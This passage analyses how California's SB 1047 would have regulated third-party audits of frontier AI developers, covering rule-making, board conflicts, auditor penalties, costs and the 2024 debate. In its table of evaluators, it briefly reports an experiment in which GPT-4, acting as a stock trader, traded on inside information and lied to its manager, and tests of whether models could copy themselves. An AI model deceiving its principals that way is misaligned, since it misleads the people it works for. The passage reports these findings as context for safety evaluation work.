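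The July version required the officer to swear to the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, to enclose the latest audit report. The August amendments dropped both requirements. An officer could therefore have declared the company compliant without mentioning that the auditor had listed several violations that year. The Attorney General would have had to compare the officer's statement with the audit report to notice the disagreement.

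The exemption from public records requests covered the protocol and the audit report, but not the statement of compliance. The Attorney General might have found other legal grounds for withholding a statement, such as trade secret protection. Still, a journalist requesting records from the state would have been more likely to get the company's own account of its model's dangers than the auditor's full report.

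## Who would have set the rules for auditors, and what penalties auditors faced

SB 1047 required yearly audits but left most of the rules for auditors to the Government Operations Agency. The agency would have had to issue audit regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them before they took effect. The Attorney General could have sought fines from auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly, but the bill's drafting makes it hard to tell how large the fine for a first offense could have been.

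### The agency's duty to write rules

In Section 11547.6(e), which the bill would have added to the state's Government Code, the California Legislature told the agency to "establish binding auditing requirements" to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process. The Legislature did not explain or rank these aims. Efficiency could easily conflict with the other three, since an auditor who spends less time at a company costs less but finds fewer problems.

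When writing the rules, the agency would have had to consider relevant standards from federal and state law, self-regulatory bodies and standards organizations. It would also have had to consider the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community. These duties would not have constrained it much, because it could have considered a standard and then rejected it.

The requirement on federal guidance was stricter. The audit rules had to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from NIST and from the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that worked on the risks of advanced AI. California could have required more of auditors than the federal guidance did, but could not have contradicted it. This partly met the trade associations' request in May that NIST's standards take precedence. It would also have given the federal government some influence over a state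 law, because new guidance could have forced California to rewrite its audit rules. In September 2024 the institute was still developing its guidance on national security risks, according to Newsom's veto message, which CalMatters reproduces.

The bill also required the agency, on the same yearly schedule, to update the compute thresholds for covered models and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The guidance was not binding, but developers had to consider it, so an auditor judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would naturally have used it too.

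Yearly rules make sense in a fast-changing field, but they would have made audit reports from different years harder to compare. If a developer's 2029 report had listed more violations than its 2028 report, the reason might have been that the company had become less careful or that the agency had told auditors to look harder. The bill also did not specify which year's rules would apply to an audit that began in November and ended in February.

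### The Board of Frontier Models

From January 1, 2026, the board would have had nine members.

| Seat | Who made the appointment |
|---|---|
| A member of the open-source community | Governor |
| A member of the AI industry | Governor |
| An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| An expert in AI safety | Governor |
| An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
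| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no specified background | Senate Rules Committee |

The bill required the Senate to confirm the governor's five appointees to the board. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a five-member board with no seats reserved for specialists in weapons, AI safety or cybersecurity. The final version still reserved no seat for someone with auditing experience, although approving the audit rules was one of the board's few jobs. The Senate Rules Committee could have appointed someone with that experience to one of its two open seats.

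The board's only specified power was to approve or reject the agency's regulations and guidance. The bill did not authorize it to write its own rules, read unredacted audit reports or discipline auditors. The Senate's floor analysis greatly overstated the board's role by describing it as a state entity that would oversee the development of these models, and Newsom used almost the same words in his veto message.

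Still, the board could have left auditors with no state rules by rejecting the agency's first set. Unlike the compute thresholds, the audit rules had no fallback. The bill also set no deadline for the board's vote and no procedure for resolving a disagreement with the agency. The January 2027 deadline was for the agency to issue its rules, so the agency could have met it while the board was still deliberating.

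#### Conflicts of interest on the board

Board members had to be free of direct and indirect outside influence and could not take instructions from anyone. They could not do work incompatible with their duties. They also could not have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board" when appointed or during their term.

The Legislature probably added these restrictions in its last round of amendments, because the Assembly's analysis of the August 22 version mentions requirements for board members but its analysis of the August 19 version does not. Earlier that summer, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, had raised concerns about conflicts of interest within the proposed Frontier Model Division.

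The ban on financial interests is hard to reconcile with the seat for a member of the AI industry, because anyone who works for a company that trains covered models has a financial interest in that company. The governor would have needed someone from a smaller firm, or perhaps a former executive who had sold their shares. It is also unclear which companies the ban covered, because the board would not have regulated anyone directly. A court would presumably have applied it to interests in developers. It might also have applied it to interests in audit firms, since the rules the board approved would bind them, and in that case their partners could not have joined the board. The bill set no waiting period before a former member could take a job with a developer.

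The board would have been less independent of the governor than of the industry. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for up to eight consecutive years. The governor could not have told members how to vote, but could have dismissed an appointee over a vote. The governor's five appointees would have been a majority, so they could have decided every question if the board used simple majority votes, which the bill did not specify. The governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the board, subject to Senate confirmation, and dismissed that officer at any time.

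### What the bill left undefined about auditors

The final bill had no accreditation scheme for auditors. They would not have needed a license, a qualification, or any experience in AI or auditing, and would not have had to register with the state. A developer could in principle have hired a large accounting firm, a small AI safety nonprofit, or a consultant working alone.

The bill also did not define independence. It barred members of the board that would approve the audit rules from owning shares in a developer, but it did not explicitly bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audited. A developer that hired a firm with a large stake in it would clearly have breached its duty to commission an independent audit. Weaker ties would have been harder to judge, such as when an audit firm also sold the developer safety consulting or the firm's founder had worked for the developer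 until the previous year. AB 1405, a later California bill on AI auditors, did restrict auditors' financial interests in the companies they audited, according to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The bill also set no limit on what a developer could pay its auditor, and it did not explicitly ban a bonus for a favorable report. A developer could have hired the same firm, with the same lead auditor, every year. For audits of American public companies, federal law requires the lead partner to step aside after five years and bars the audit firm from selling the client certain other services. SB 1047 had no equivalent of either rule.

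The agency could probably have filled most of these gaps. The Legislature had made independence one of the aims of the rules, so the agency very likely had the power to ban share ownership or require developers to change auditors every few years. A cap on fees would have been harder to defend, although the agency could have argued that it promoted efficiency.

The agency's power to create an accreditation scheme is more doubtful. The July amendments replaced accreditation with guidance, and the August amendments made the rules binding without restoring accreditation. If the agency had tried to license auditors, an excluded firm could have argued that the Legislature had considered and dropped the idea. The agency might have achieved much the same result by setting minimum qualifications and requiring each developer to check that its auditor met them.

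The bill's whistleblower section might have given auditors some protection from their clients. It defined "employee" to include contractors involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm", which seems to include auditors. If the definition did cover auditors, a developer could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop its auditor from telling the Attorney General about violations, or retaliated by dropping the firm the following year. But the bill took its definition of "contractor" from a labor law on public works, so a developer could have disputed this.

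### The standard before the first rules

The bill required audits from January 2026, up to a year before the rules were due. Until the first rules took effect, the only standard for audit quality was that auditors should follow "best practices for auditors".

The bill did not specify which auditors it meant. Financial auditors have detailed standards on evidence and independence, and inspectors who check factories against ISO standards have their own. Neither group has an established way to decide whether a company has properly tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons. After the August amendments, no state body had to explain what best practices meant before the binding rules were due.

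It is also doubtful that an auditor could have been punished for ignoring best practices, because the law instead required the developer to hire an auditor that followed them. A developer that hired one that didn't would have broken the law, but it is not clear that the auditor would have. The main duties the clause gave auditors were to follow the agency's regulations, produce a report with the required contents, and not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in it. Until the agency issued regulations, only the last two would have had any effect.

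If an auditor had spent two afternoons at a developer's office, read whatever the company provided and written an honest report with all the required parts, the Attorney General could have argued that the report lacked the "detailed assessment" the bill required. That is a fairly weak basis for punishing a very poor audit, and the case would have been much easier to prove with proper rules on evidence and testing.

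### Penalties for auditors

Section 22606(a)(3) covered fines for auditors and for companies that operated large computing clusters. With one exception, which looks like a drafting error, the Attorney General could seek a fine only if an auditor violated the audit clause or the agency's regulations "intentionally or with reckless disregard", so ordinary carelessness was not enough. For example, an auditor would not have been fined for overlooking a missing test record, or for knowing too little biology to notice that a test was useless, unless taking the job with so little knowledge was itself reckless.

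The bill set maximum fines of $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", $100,000 for any subsequent violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Section 22604 contained the duties of computing cluster operators, so an auditor could not have violated it by doing a bad audit. That leaves at least three ways to read the fine for an auditor's first violation:

- The limit was $50,000, and the Legislature mentioned Section 22604 by mistake or forgot to mention the audit clause beside it.
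- The only limit was the $10 million total, because the $50,000 limit applied only to cluster operators.
- There was no fine, because the bill did not give an amount.

The $50,000 limit is the most plausible reading. The Legislature had no obvious reason to protect a cloud computing company with a low limit while exposing a small audit firm to a $10 million fine. It also probably did not mean to exempt auditors from penalties for a first offense, since the clause expressly makes them liable and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The Attorney General might still have sought a larger fine against an auditor who helped hide something very serious, but courts are usually reluctant to impose heavy penalties based on unclear wording.

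If the limit was $50,000, the $10 million limit on the total would rarely have mattered. One hundred related violations would have cost an auditor at most $9.95 million, so the total limit would have applied only from the 101st. The bill also did not define what counted as one violation. An auditor who made 20 false statements in one report would have faced up to $50,000 if the report counted as one violation, or up to $1.95 million if each statement counted separately.

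Fines of $50,000 or $100,000 would probably not have deterred a large firm with a valuable client. A developer whose violation caused serious harm could have been fined at least $10 million, 200 times the $50,000 fine, if its model cost over $100 million to train. The lack of accreditation would have weakened deterrence further, because a dishonest auditor would have had no license to lose.

Besides fines, the Attorney General could have sought damages and court orders for violations of the bill, and the $10 million limit applied only to fines. A court could perhaps have ordered a dishonest firm to stop doing these audits, which would have hurt it more than a $50,000 fine. Fraud could have led to punitive damages. The bill also left other laws in place, so a developer could still have sued its auditor for breach of contract or professional negligence.

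### Two wrong cross-references

The bill also appears to cite the wrong provision in two places that affect auditors. AGORA's plain-text copy has the same references as the official text.

The audit clause in Section 22603(e)(2) referred to subdivision (d) of Section 11547.6, which covered compute thresholds, but the audit rules were in subdivision (e).

Even if no court had corrected the wrong letter, it would have made little difference, giving a defense lawyer only a weak additional argument. Subdivision (e) made the audit rules binding and expressly applied them to these audits. The penalty clause also covered regulations issued under Section 11547.6 as a whole, so an auditor who deliberately ignored the audit rules could still have been fined.

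The other mistake was in the penalty clause, which exempted violations of paragraph (6) of the audit clause from the requirement that the Attorney General prove intent or recklessness. Paragraph (6) required the developer to publish the redacted audit report and give the Attorney General access to the full one, but it required nothing of the auditor. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. A separate requirement of intent would have been unnecessary there, because the ban already covered only knowing misrepresentations.

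An auditor who lied would have been liable despite the mistake, because the penalty clause also covered intentional violations of every other paragraph of the audit clause, including paragraph (7), with the same maximum fines. The mistake could have done real damage only if a court had held an auditor responsible for a developer's failure to publish the report, which is very unlikely. The stray reference to Section 22604 was a bigger problem because it left unclear how much an auditor would have had to pay.

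### What the rules and the board would have cost the state

There is no good estimate of what the board and the rule-making would have cost the state under the final bill. The most common figure is $5 million to $10 million a year, which the Government Operations Agency gave the Assembly Appropriations Committee for its August 7 hearing. It covered the July version of the bill, so it included the cost of running the Frontier Model Division as well as the board. It may also have included accreditation work, which the committee's summary still listed among the Division's duties even though the July amendments had removed it.

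After the August amendments abolished the Division, the Assembly's analyses described the agency's costs only as "unknown but potentially significant". The Senate's analysis of the final text returned to the $5 million to $10 million figure and still attributed it partly to the abolished Division. The true cost would probably have been lower because the agency no longer had to review developers' yearly certifications, although it now had to write binding audit rules every year instead of issuing guidance.

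The Department of Technology expected to pay $3.7 million a year for 16 new positions on CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. At that rate, about $231,000 per position, $5 million to $10 million would pay for roughly 22 to 43 people.

The Government Operations Agency might have found it harder to recruit AI specialists than to fund their positions. The Department of Technology told the committee that private employers often paid these specialists two or three times as much as the state, and could add bonuses and stock. The department had therefore budgeted heavily for outside consultants, and the committee expected the agency to have similar trouble hiring. If the agency had also relied on consultants, some of the people helping to write the audit rules might have worked for firms that hoped to do the audits.

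The Department of Justice would also have had costs. The August 7 analysis estimated them at between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year, depending on the number of violations and how many cases the department brought. The later Assembly analyses gave no figure. They mentioned the work of reviewing developers' statements of compliance, but not reading audit reports.

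Most of this money would have come from the state's General Fund, which faced a structural deficit of tens of billions of dollars over the following years. The bill made CalCompute conditional on the Legislature funding it but set no such condition for the board or the audit rules, so the agency would have had to write the rules even if the Legislature gave it no extra money.

These sums are small compared with the cost of supervising AI companies directly. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature on the budget, estimated in January 2026 that a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally have covered that cost.

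## Summer 2024: the objection that no qualified auditors existed

SB 1047 did not require auditors to have any qualifications, and a natural objection was that in 2024 nobody was qualified to do the audits. The objection combines four claims: there were no agreed standards to audit against, too few people had the skills, auditors paid by developers would not be independent, and giving outsiders access would endanger secrets. Opponents of the bill often complained that year about missing standards, but they nearly always meant standards for the tests that developers would have to run, and they rarely mentioned auditors.

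### What opponents wrote about audits

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, was an exception. In a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, its chief legal officer listed the duty to hire an outside auditor among the bill's burdens. The firm argued that a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks" for assessing AI safety would make audits hard for both auditors and companies, and that audit reports could expose confidential information. These points take up one paragraph of the letter, which is mostly about liability, startups and the constitution.

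Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener five days later. She called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not mention audits, but she worried that developers had no standardized way to find out whether a model could cause a critical harm.

The trade associations did not mention auditors either. BSA, a software industry group whose members included Microsoft and OpenAI, called technical standards for AI "nascent" in an April 1 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee and again in a June 11 letter (BSA, 2024). Both letters were written before the bill required an audit, so the omission means little. But BSA also left audits out of a September 17 post criticizing SB 1047, when the bill on Newsom's desk required one every year (BSA, 2024).

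The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) helped write the industry's joint letter in May, sent legislators its *Floor Alert* (2024) in August, and joined 13 other groups on September 6 in asking Newsom for a veto (CalChamber, 2024). None of these documents discusses audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" in an August 22 letter that does not mention audits either.

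Google and Meta belonged to NetChoice, another trade association. In August, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups jointly asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their request criticizes the compute thresholds in some detail but does not criticize the audits. Meta also wrote to Wiener. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

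Some opponents may have missed the audit clause because they were arguing against old versions of the bill. On August 6 the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) quoted a rule about "hazardous capability", a term the Assembly had removed in June. On the same day Engine (2024), which lobbies for startups, objected to a safety determination before training that was also no longer in the bill. Other opponents were more worried about being sued over what strangers did with their models, so they were unlikely to spend much of their letters on the cost of an auditor.

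### Standards to audit against

The industry made its general case about standards most clearly in an August 30 letter to Newsom from the Software and Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association. SIIA and CTA (2024) said the bill assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse and error in frontier models. "That is simply not the case," they wrote, adding that the metrics were still in their infancy.

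The objection was largely true, but the letters understated how much guidance existed. In July 2024, NIST published draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. It set out seven objectives, including planning for misuse, preventing theft of the model and measuring the risk before release, and it recommended practices and documentation for each. The guidance was voluntary and still open for public comment. It was also written for developers, so it gave auditors little help in deciding how much evidence to collect or how many records to sample.

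Opponents used the draft in conflicting ways. Lofgren wrote in early August that the guidance developers would have to follow did not yet exist, which was correct if she meant final guidance. CalChamber cited the draft as evidence that the federal government was already acting and that California did not need to. If the draft was good enough to make a state law unnecessary, it could probably have given auditors a starting point.

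The bill also partly addressed this objection by requiring a developer's protocol to be specific enough for a third party to check. An auditor would have had at least one written standard, the company's own, and could have judged whether the developer had followed it without an industry benchmark.

That answer does not cover the duty of reasonable care, because there was no agreement on what counted as an adequate test. Andreessen Horowitz was right about this part of the work. Accounting firms would have found it especially awkward, because their professional standards for this kind of engagement require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A firm could have reported whether a developer ran the tests in its protocol, but might well have refused to sign an opinion on whether the developer had been reasonable. Firms would not have been required to give an overall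 verdict, which would at least have made the job easier to accept.

The July version of the bill would have helped here, because it made developers name the test results that would count as a pass. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 to ask him to reconsider this requirement. They thought a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet it, particularly for modified copies of its model. They did not discuss audits. The August amendments dropped the requirement.

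The industry's alternative, set out in the May letter from SIIA, CalChamber and their allies, was for legislators to wait until NIST finished its work before considering safety protocols tied to its standards. Waiting would have avoided some confusion, but it would also have made California's timing depend on a federal agency that had no obligation to produce a standard for auditors. It is also not obvious what finishing would mean when the models change every few months.

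When Andreessen Horowitz complained about missing metrics, the first audits were not due until 2028, which left more than three years to develop some. The August amendments moved the date to January 2026, which made the objection much stronger. SIIA, CTA, CalChamber and BSA all wrote to or about Newsom after the change, but none of them raised the objection.

### Who could have done the work in mid-2024

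Most people who say that no auditors existed mean that too few people could do the audits. That claim is hard to find in the 2024 letters. It became common a year later, in the debate over two other California bills. In an April 2025 letter on AB 1018, about software that makes decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, CalChamber (2025) argued that the "limited number of auditors available" would let existing auditors charge inflated fees. In August, TechNet (2025) asked for that bill's auditor requirements to be deleted. Commenting on AB 1405, BSA called the AI auditing ecosystem "immature".

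These arguments apply only partly to SB 1047. A law on decision software can apply to thousands of businesses with very different tools. SB 1047 would have applied to a few companies and needed far fewer auditors, but those auditors would have needed more knowledge of cyberattacks, biological weapons and the training of very large models.

In the summer of 2024 there were two groups with relevant experience, and they had done different kinds of work.

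| Organization | Work in mid-2024 | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a US nonprofit | Tested whether models could complete long tasks without human help | Model evaluation |
| Apollo Research, based in London | Tested models for deceptive behavior | Model evaluation |
| UK AI Safety Institute, a government body | Tested several companies' models, including on chemistry, biology and hacking | Model evaluation |
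| US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Drafted guidance and negotiated access to models for testing | Mostly preparation for model evaluation |
| Accounting and security audit firms | Checked companies' security controls and management against published standards | Compliance audit, but not of duties like those in SB 1047 |

METR had the longest record. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in early 2023 to see whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves. Apollo Research was newer and best known for an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure, traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about it. These were all tests of models rather than checks on a company's conduct.

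The government institutes were not realistic candidates for auditors. They had scientists and some access to unreleased models but did not sell audits. The US institute announced its first formal agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on August 29, the day the Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval.

Accounting and security firms had the opposite strengths. They knew how to plan an audit, sample records, interview staff and write a report that others could rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic already paid for outside audits of their information security, which many business customers expect. Such firms could have checked the more routine duties in Section 22603, and much of the cybersecurity duty, almost at once. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had come out in December 2023, but ISO did not publish its requirements for the firms that certify companies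 against it until 2025.

Neither accounting firms nor technical specialists could have done a good SB 1047 audit alone, though a joint team probably could have done a fair one. The accounting firm would have run the audit and signed the report, and the specialists would have judged whether the biological and cybersecurity tests made sense. Financial auditors already work this way when they bring in an actuary to check an insurer's estimates. The bill did not forbid this arrangement, and the lead auditor's signature would have shown who was responsible.

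#### How many audits there would have been

The most effective reply to the claim that there were too few qualified auditors is that the bill's thresholds would have kept the number of audits very small. Engine, which opposed the bill, accepted that the law would apply to very few developers if it were already in force, but expected the number to grow.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed that the bill would stay narrow. The firm wrote that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and cited companies that had raised more than that from investors. But a company that raises $100 million doesn't necessarily spend it all on computing power for one model.

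The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. This misreads the bill, which used that threshold only for fine-tuning. By the usual estimates, none of the three reached the threshold for new models, 10^26 operations.

The firm made a stronger argument about growth, citing an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would pass 10^26 after about ten months, and one that started at 10^25 would need about 20 months. Several developers could therefore have been covered by early 2026. After that, the $100 million test would have slowed the increase in covered developers as computing became cheaper.

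If six developers had needed an audit in the first year, and each audit had taken eight people four months, the work would have occupied 16 people full time for a year. The large accounting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and could easily have supplied the general auditors. Specialists would have been harder to find, because the developers wanted to hire the same people and could pay them very well. Still, recruiting a few dozen experts over 15 months would have been much easier than creating a profession.

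With only six possible clients, few audit firms would have bothered to train specialists, and losing one client could have ruined a firm that did.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

None of the 2024 letters from Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren or the trade associations argued that auditors would be too close to the developers. That objection comes more naturally from people who want strict audits than from companies that dislike the law. The bill was nonetheless weak on this point.

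The shortage of specialists would have made independence harder to achieve, because those who knew most about frontier models often had ties to the companies that built them. METR, for example, did not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they gave it free access to models and computing credits. In 2023 it had proposed the kind of voluntary safety policy that Anthropic and others then adopted, and it had advised Anthropic on its version. If METR had audited Anthropic under SB 1047, it might have had to judge a protocol based partly on its own ideas. An accounting firm would have had fewer intellectual ties, but it might have sold tax advice to the developer it audited or hoped to sell it consulting.

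The usual reply is that other audits have the same problem and manage it with rules. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, must not have provided the platform with related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. They cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and their fee cannot depend on the result. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

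The Government Operations Agency could have copied most of these rules, though perhaps not in time for the first year of audits. But the field had perhaps a few dozen suitable specialists, and excluding everyone who had recently worked for or advised a developer could have left very few. At least at first, California would have had to choose between auditors who knew the technology well and auditors with no connection to the companies.

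### Secrets

Andreessen Horowitz argued most directly that the audits could expose secrets. It wrote that the bill had no protection for the "highly confidential and potentially privileged information" that might go into audit reports. It warned that a competitor or a criminal could get this information with a simple request under the California Public Records Act.

The August amendments dealt with most of this by allowing redactions and exempting the Attorney General's copies from public records requests. They did not address legal privilege, which usually protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. Showing such a communication to an outsider can destroy the protection. If an auditor had asked for a lawyer's memo on whether a test was adequate, the developer would have had a good reason to refuse, and the bill gave no guidance on how to resolve the dispute.

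In June, BSA raised a related concern about the developer's own certification, arguing that a written account of how a protocol might fail could give malicious actors "instructions for how to exploit the covered model". An audit report would have carried a similar risk, since it had to list violations. The right to redact for public safety was a reasonable answer for the published copy, but at least the developer and the auditor would still have held the full report, and the auditor's computers might have been much easier to break into.

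In May, the trade associations had asked that developers, rather than California, hold the sensitive documents, and an audit came close to meeting that request. An auditor can read documents in the developer's office, watch a test on the developer's machines and leave with only notes. Almost no part of a compliance audit would require a copy of the model's weights, the most valuable thing a thief could take. Security auditors already work with confidential material under contract, and the agency could have set rules for storing it.

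### Whether a mandate creates auditors

The remaining reply to the objection is that audits become available once a law requires them. Few firms will train people for a service that nobody has to buy, so there may have been no auditing industry in 2024 because no law required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used similar reasoning in 2025, when it delayed the audits in a later bill to let a "nascent industry" grow. Two laws already in force in 2024 allow a rough test of this idea.

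#### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023, after the city postponed it twice while it finished the rules.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign. Anyone with the data and some statistical training can do this calculation, so finding qualified auditors should have been easy.

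Even so, few employers posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, less than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score outweighs every other factor, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the rules, or might have ignored the rules. Wright and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, which is why they called the result "null compliance". An employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool and post nothing,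 which may explain why the published ratios look so good.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, a study of the same law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors existed, but the mandate had not produced a clear profession or much demand for one. Fines of at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones gave employers little reason to be cautious.

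#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the act, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifying why it won't.

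These audits resemble the ones in SB 1047 much more closely, because the clients are few and rich and the auditor has to judge whether measures against serious risks are reasonable and effective. The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. Nobody had done an audit like this before, and the Commission did not adopt detailed rules for it until that October. The platforms still found auditors, and published the first reports in late 2024. Most hired one of the four largest accounting firms. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing algorithms.

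The firms mostly adapted their existing methods, roughly as they would have done in California. As expected, the lack of standards caused problems. Where the act was vague, some auditors used definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied, and some gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors were in place in well under two years, but it is much less certain how deeply they examined the platforms' handling of risk.

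#### How SB 1047 compares

The supply of auditors probably explains little of the difference between the two laws, since the New York audit is far easier. A large platform cannot plausibly deny that it has 45 million users, and it can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for violating the Digital Services Act. Employers could decide that the New York law did not apply to them, and they risked very little if they were wrong.

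SB 1047's coverage was closer to the European law's. A developer would have known how much computing power it had used, and would have had some room to argue only about the cost. The bill's penalties for skipping an audit were closer to New York's, since the likely consequence was only a court order to hire an auditor. But the developers were few and prominent, so journalists and the Attorney General would have noticed a missing report within a year or so.

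If Newsom had signed the bill at the end of September 2024, developers would have had 15 months before the audit requirement began, about as long as the first European platforms had between designation and the end of their first audit year. That would probably have been enough time for each developer to find a firm willing to sign a report, but the firms were much less likely to agree by then on what counts as a careful test for biological weapons.

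## August and September 2024: audits in the vote and the veto

The annual audit requirement had little to do with the passage of SB 1047 or its veto. Legislative staff listed it among the bill's duties, but legislators, lobbyists and pollsters paid far more attention to other parts of the bill. Governor Newsom did not mention audits when he explained the veto.

### The floor votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to the official record on CalMatters. Early reports differed slightly. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly, where a bill needs at least 41 votes to pass, and the Senate's presiding officer announced 29 to 9. Legislators can add or change votes later in the day if the result stays the same, which probably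 explains the difference.

In the Assembly, nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. One of the Democrats, Jacqui Irwin, had voted in committee in June for the version with the much stricter certificate requirement, so the yearly audit was probably not Irwin's reason for opposing the bill.

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. Six of the nine senators had not voted in May, and two (Josh Becker and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh) had voted yes. The May version had let companies audit themselves, so the mandatory outside audit was new to the Senate. But the Assembly had rewritten most of the bill in the meantime, and no senator gave a reason on the floor.

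The Senate's only vote on compulsory outside audits followed a speech that did not mention them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*. Wiener spoke for well under a minute, and nobody else spoke. He told his colleagues that the Assembly had significantly narrowed the requirements on developers, and he listed changes to civil penalties, criminal penalties, injunctions and the choice of state agency, "as well as other amendments".

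### How legislative staff described the audit

Staff in both houses wrote analyses for members to read before voting. Each analysis covered the audit in one line of a list of duties and publication of the audit reports in another.

The Assembly staff's comments also mentioned auditing, but misleadingly. They said developers would have to assess the risks of their models and implement safeguards, "subject to third-party auditing, before using or releasing them". A member could easily have concluded that an auditor had to examine each model before its release, which had been roughly true only of the June version of the bill.

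The same staff tried to correct what they called misconceptions about the bill. They denied that it created a licensing regime, banned models above a certain size or imposed exorbitant costs on startups, and they assured open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Between August 19 and August 22, they added that the bill did not make developers strictly liable (liable even if they had been careful) for harm that other people caused. They apparently saw no misconceptions about audits to correct.

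### What people argued about instead

Most of the public argument was about four other subjects:

- whether developers would be liable for what strangers did with their models;
- whether the bill would discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to download and modify;
- whether computing power and cost were sensible ways to decide which models to regulate;
- whether Congress, rather than California, should regulate AI.

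Audits came up mainly in Anthropic's letters and in one paragraph of Andreessen Horowitz's long letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce instead devoted much of its August letter to small businesses, which it feared would lose access to open-source models.

The clearest complaint about audits in the final weeks came in Anthropic's letter of August 21, which objected to the state's power over auditing. The letter matters most here because Anthropic would have had to commission the audits and was writing directly to Governor Newsom. Anthropic still mildly favored the bill, telling Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

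OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any specific provision of the bill, and that leaving the state would not help a company avoid the law, which would apply to anyone doing business in California. If Wiener described the letter correctly, OpenAI did not object specifically to the audits.

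#### Letters from employees and researchers

Supporters did not emphasize the audits either. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. This argument supported the duties an auditor would have checked rather than the audit itself.

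The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had written in support of the bill in early August. They presented it as a bare minimum and pointed out that it relied on companies' own risk assessments. That was a sensible way to reassure legislators who feared heavy regulation, but it drew attention away from the independent audit requirement.

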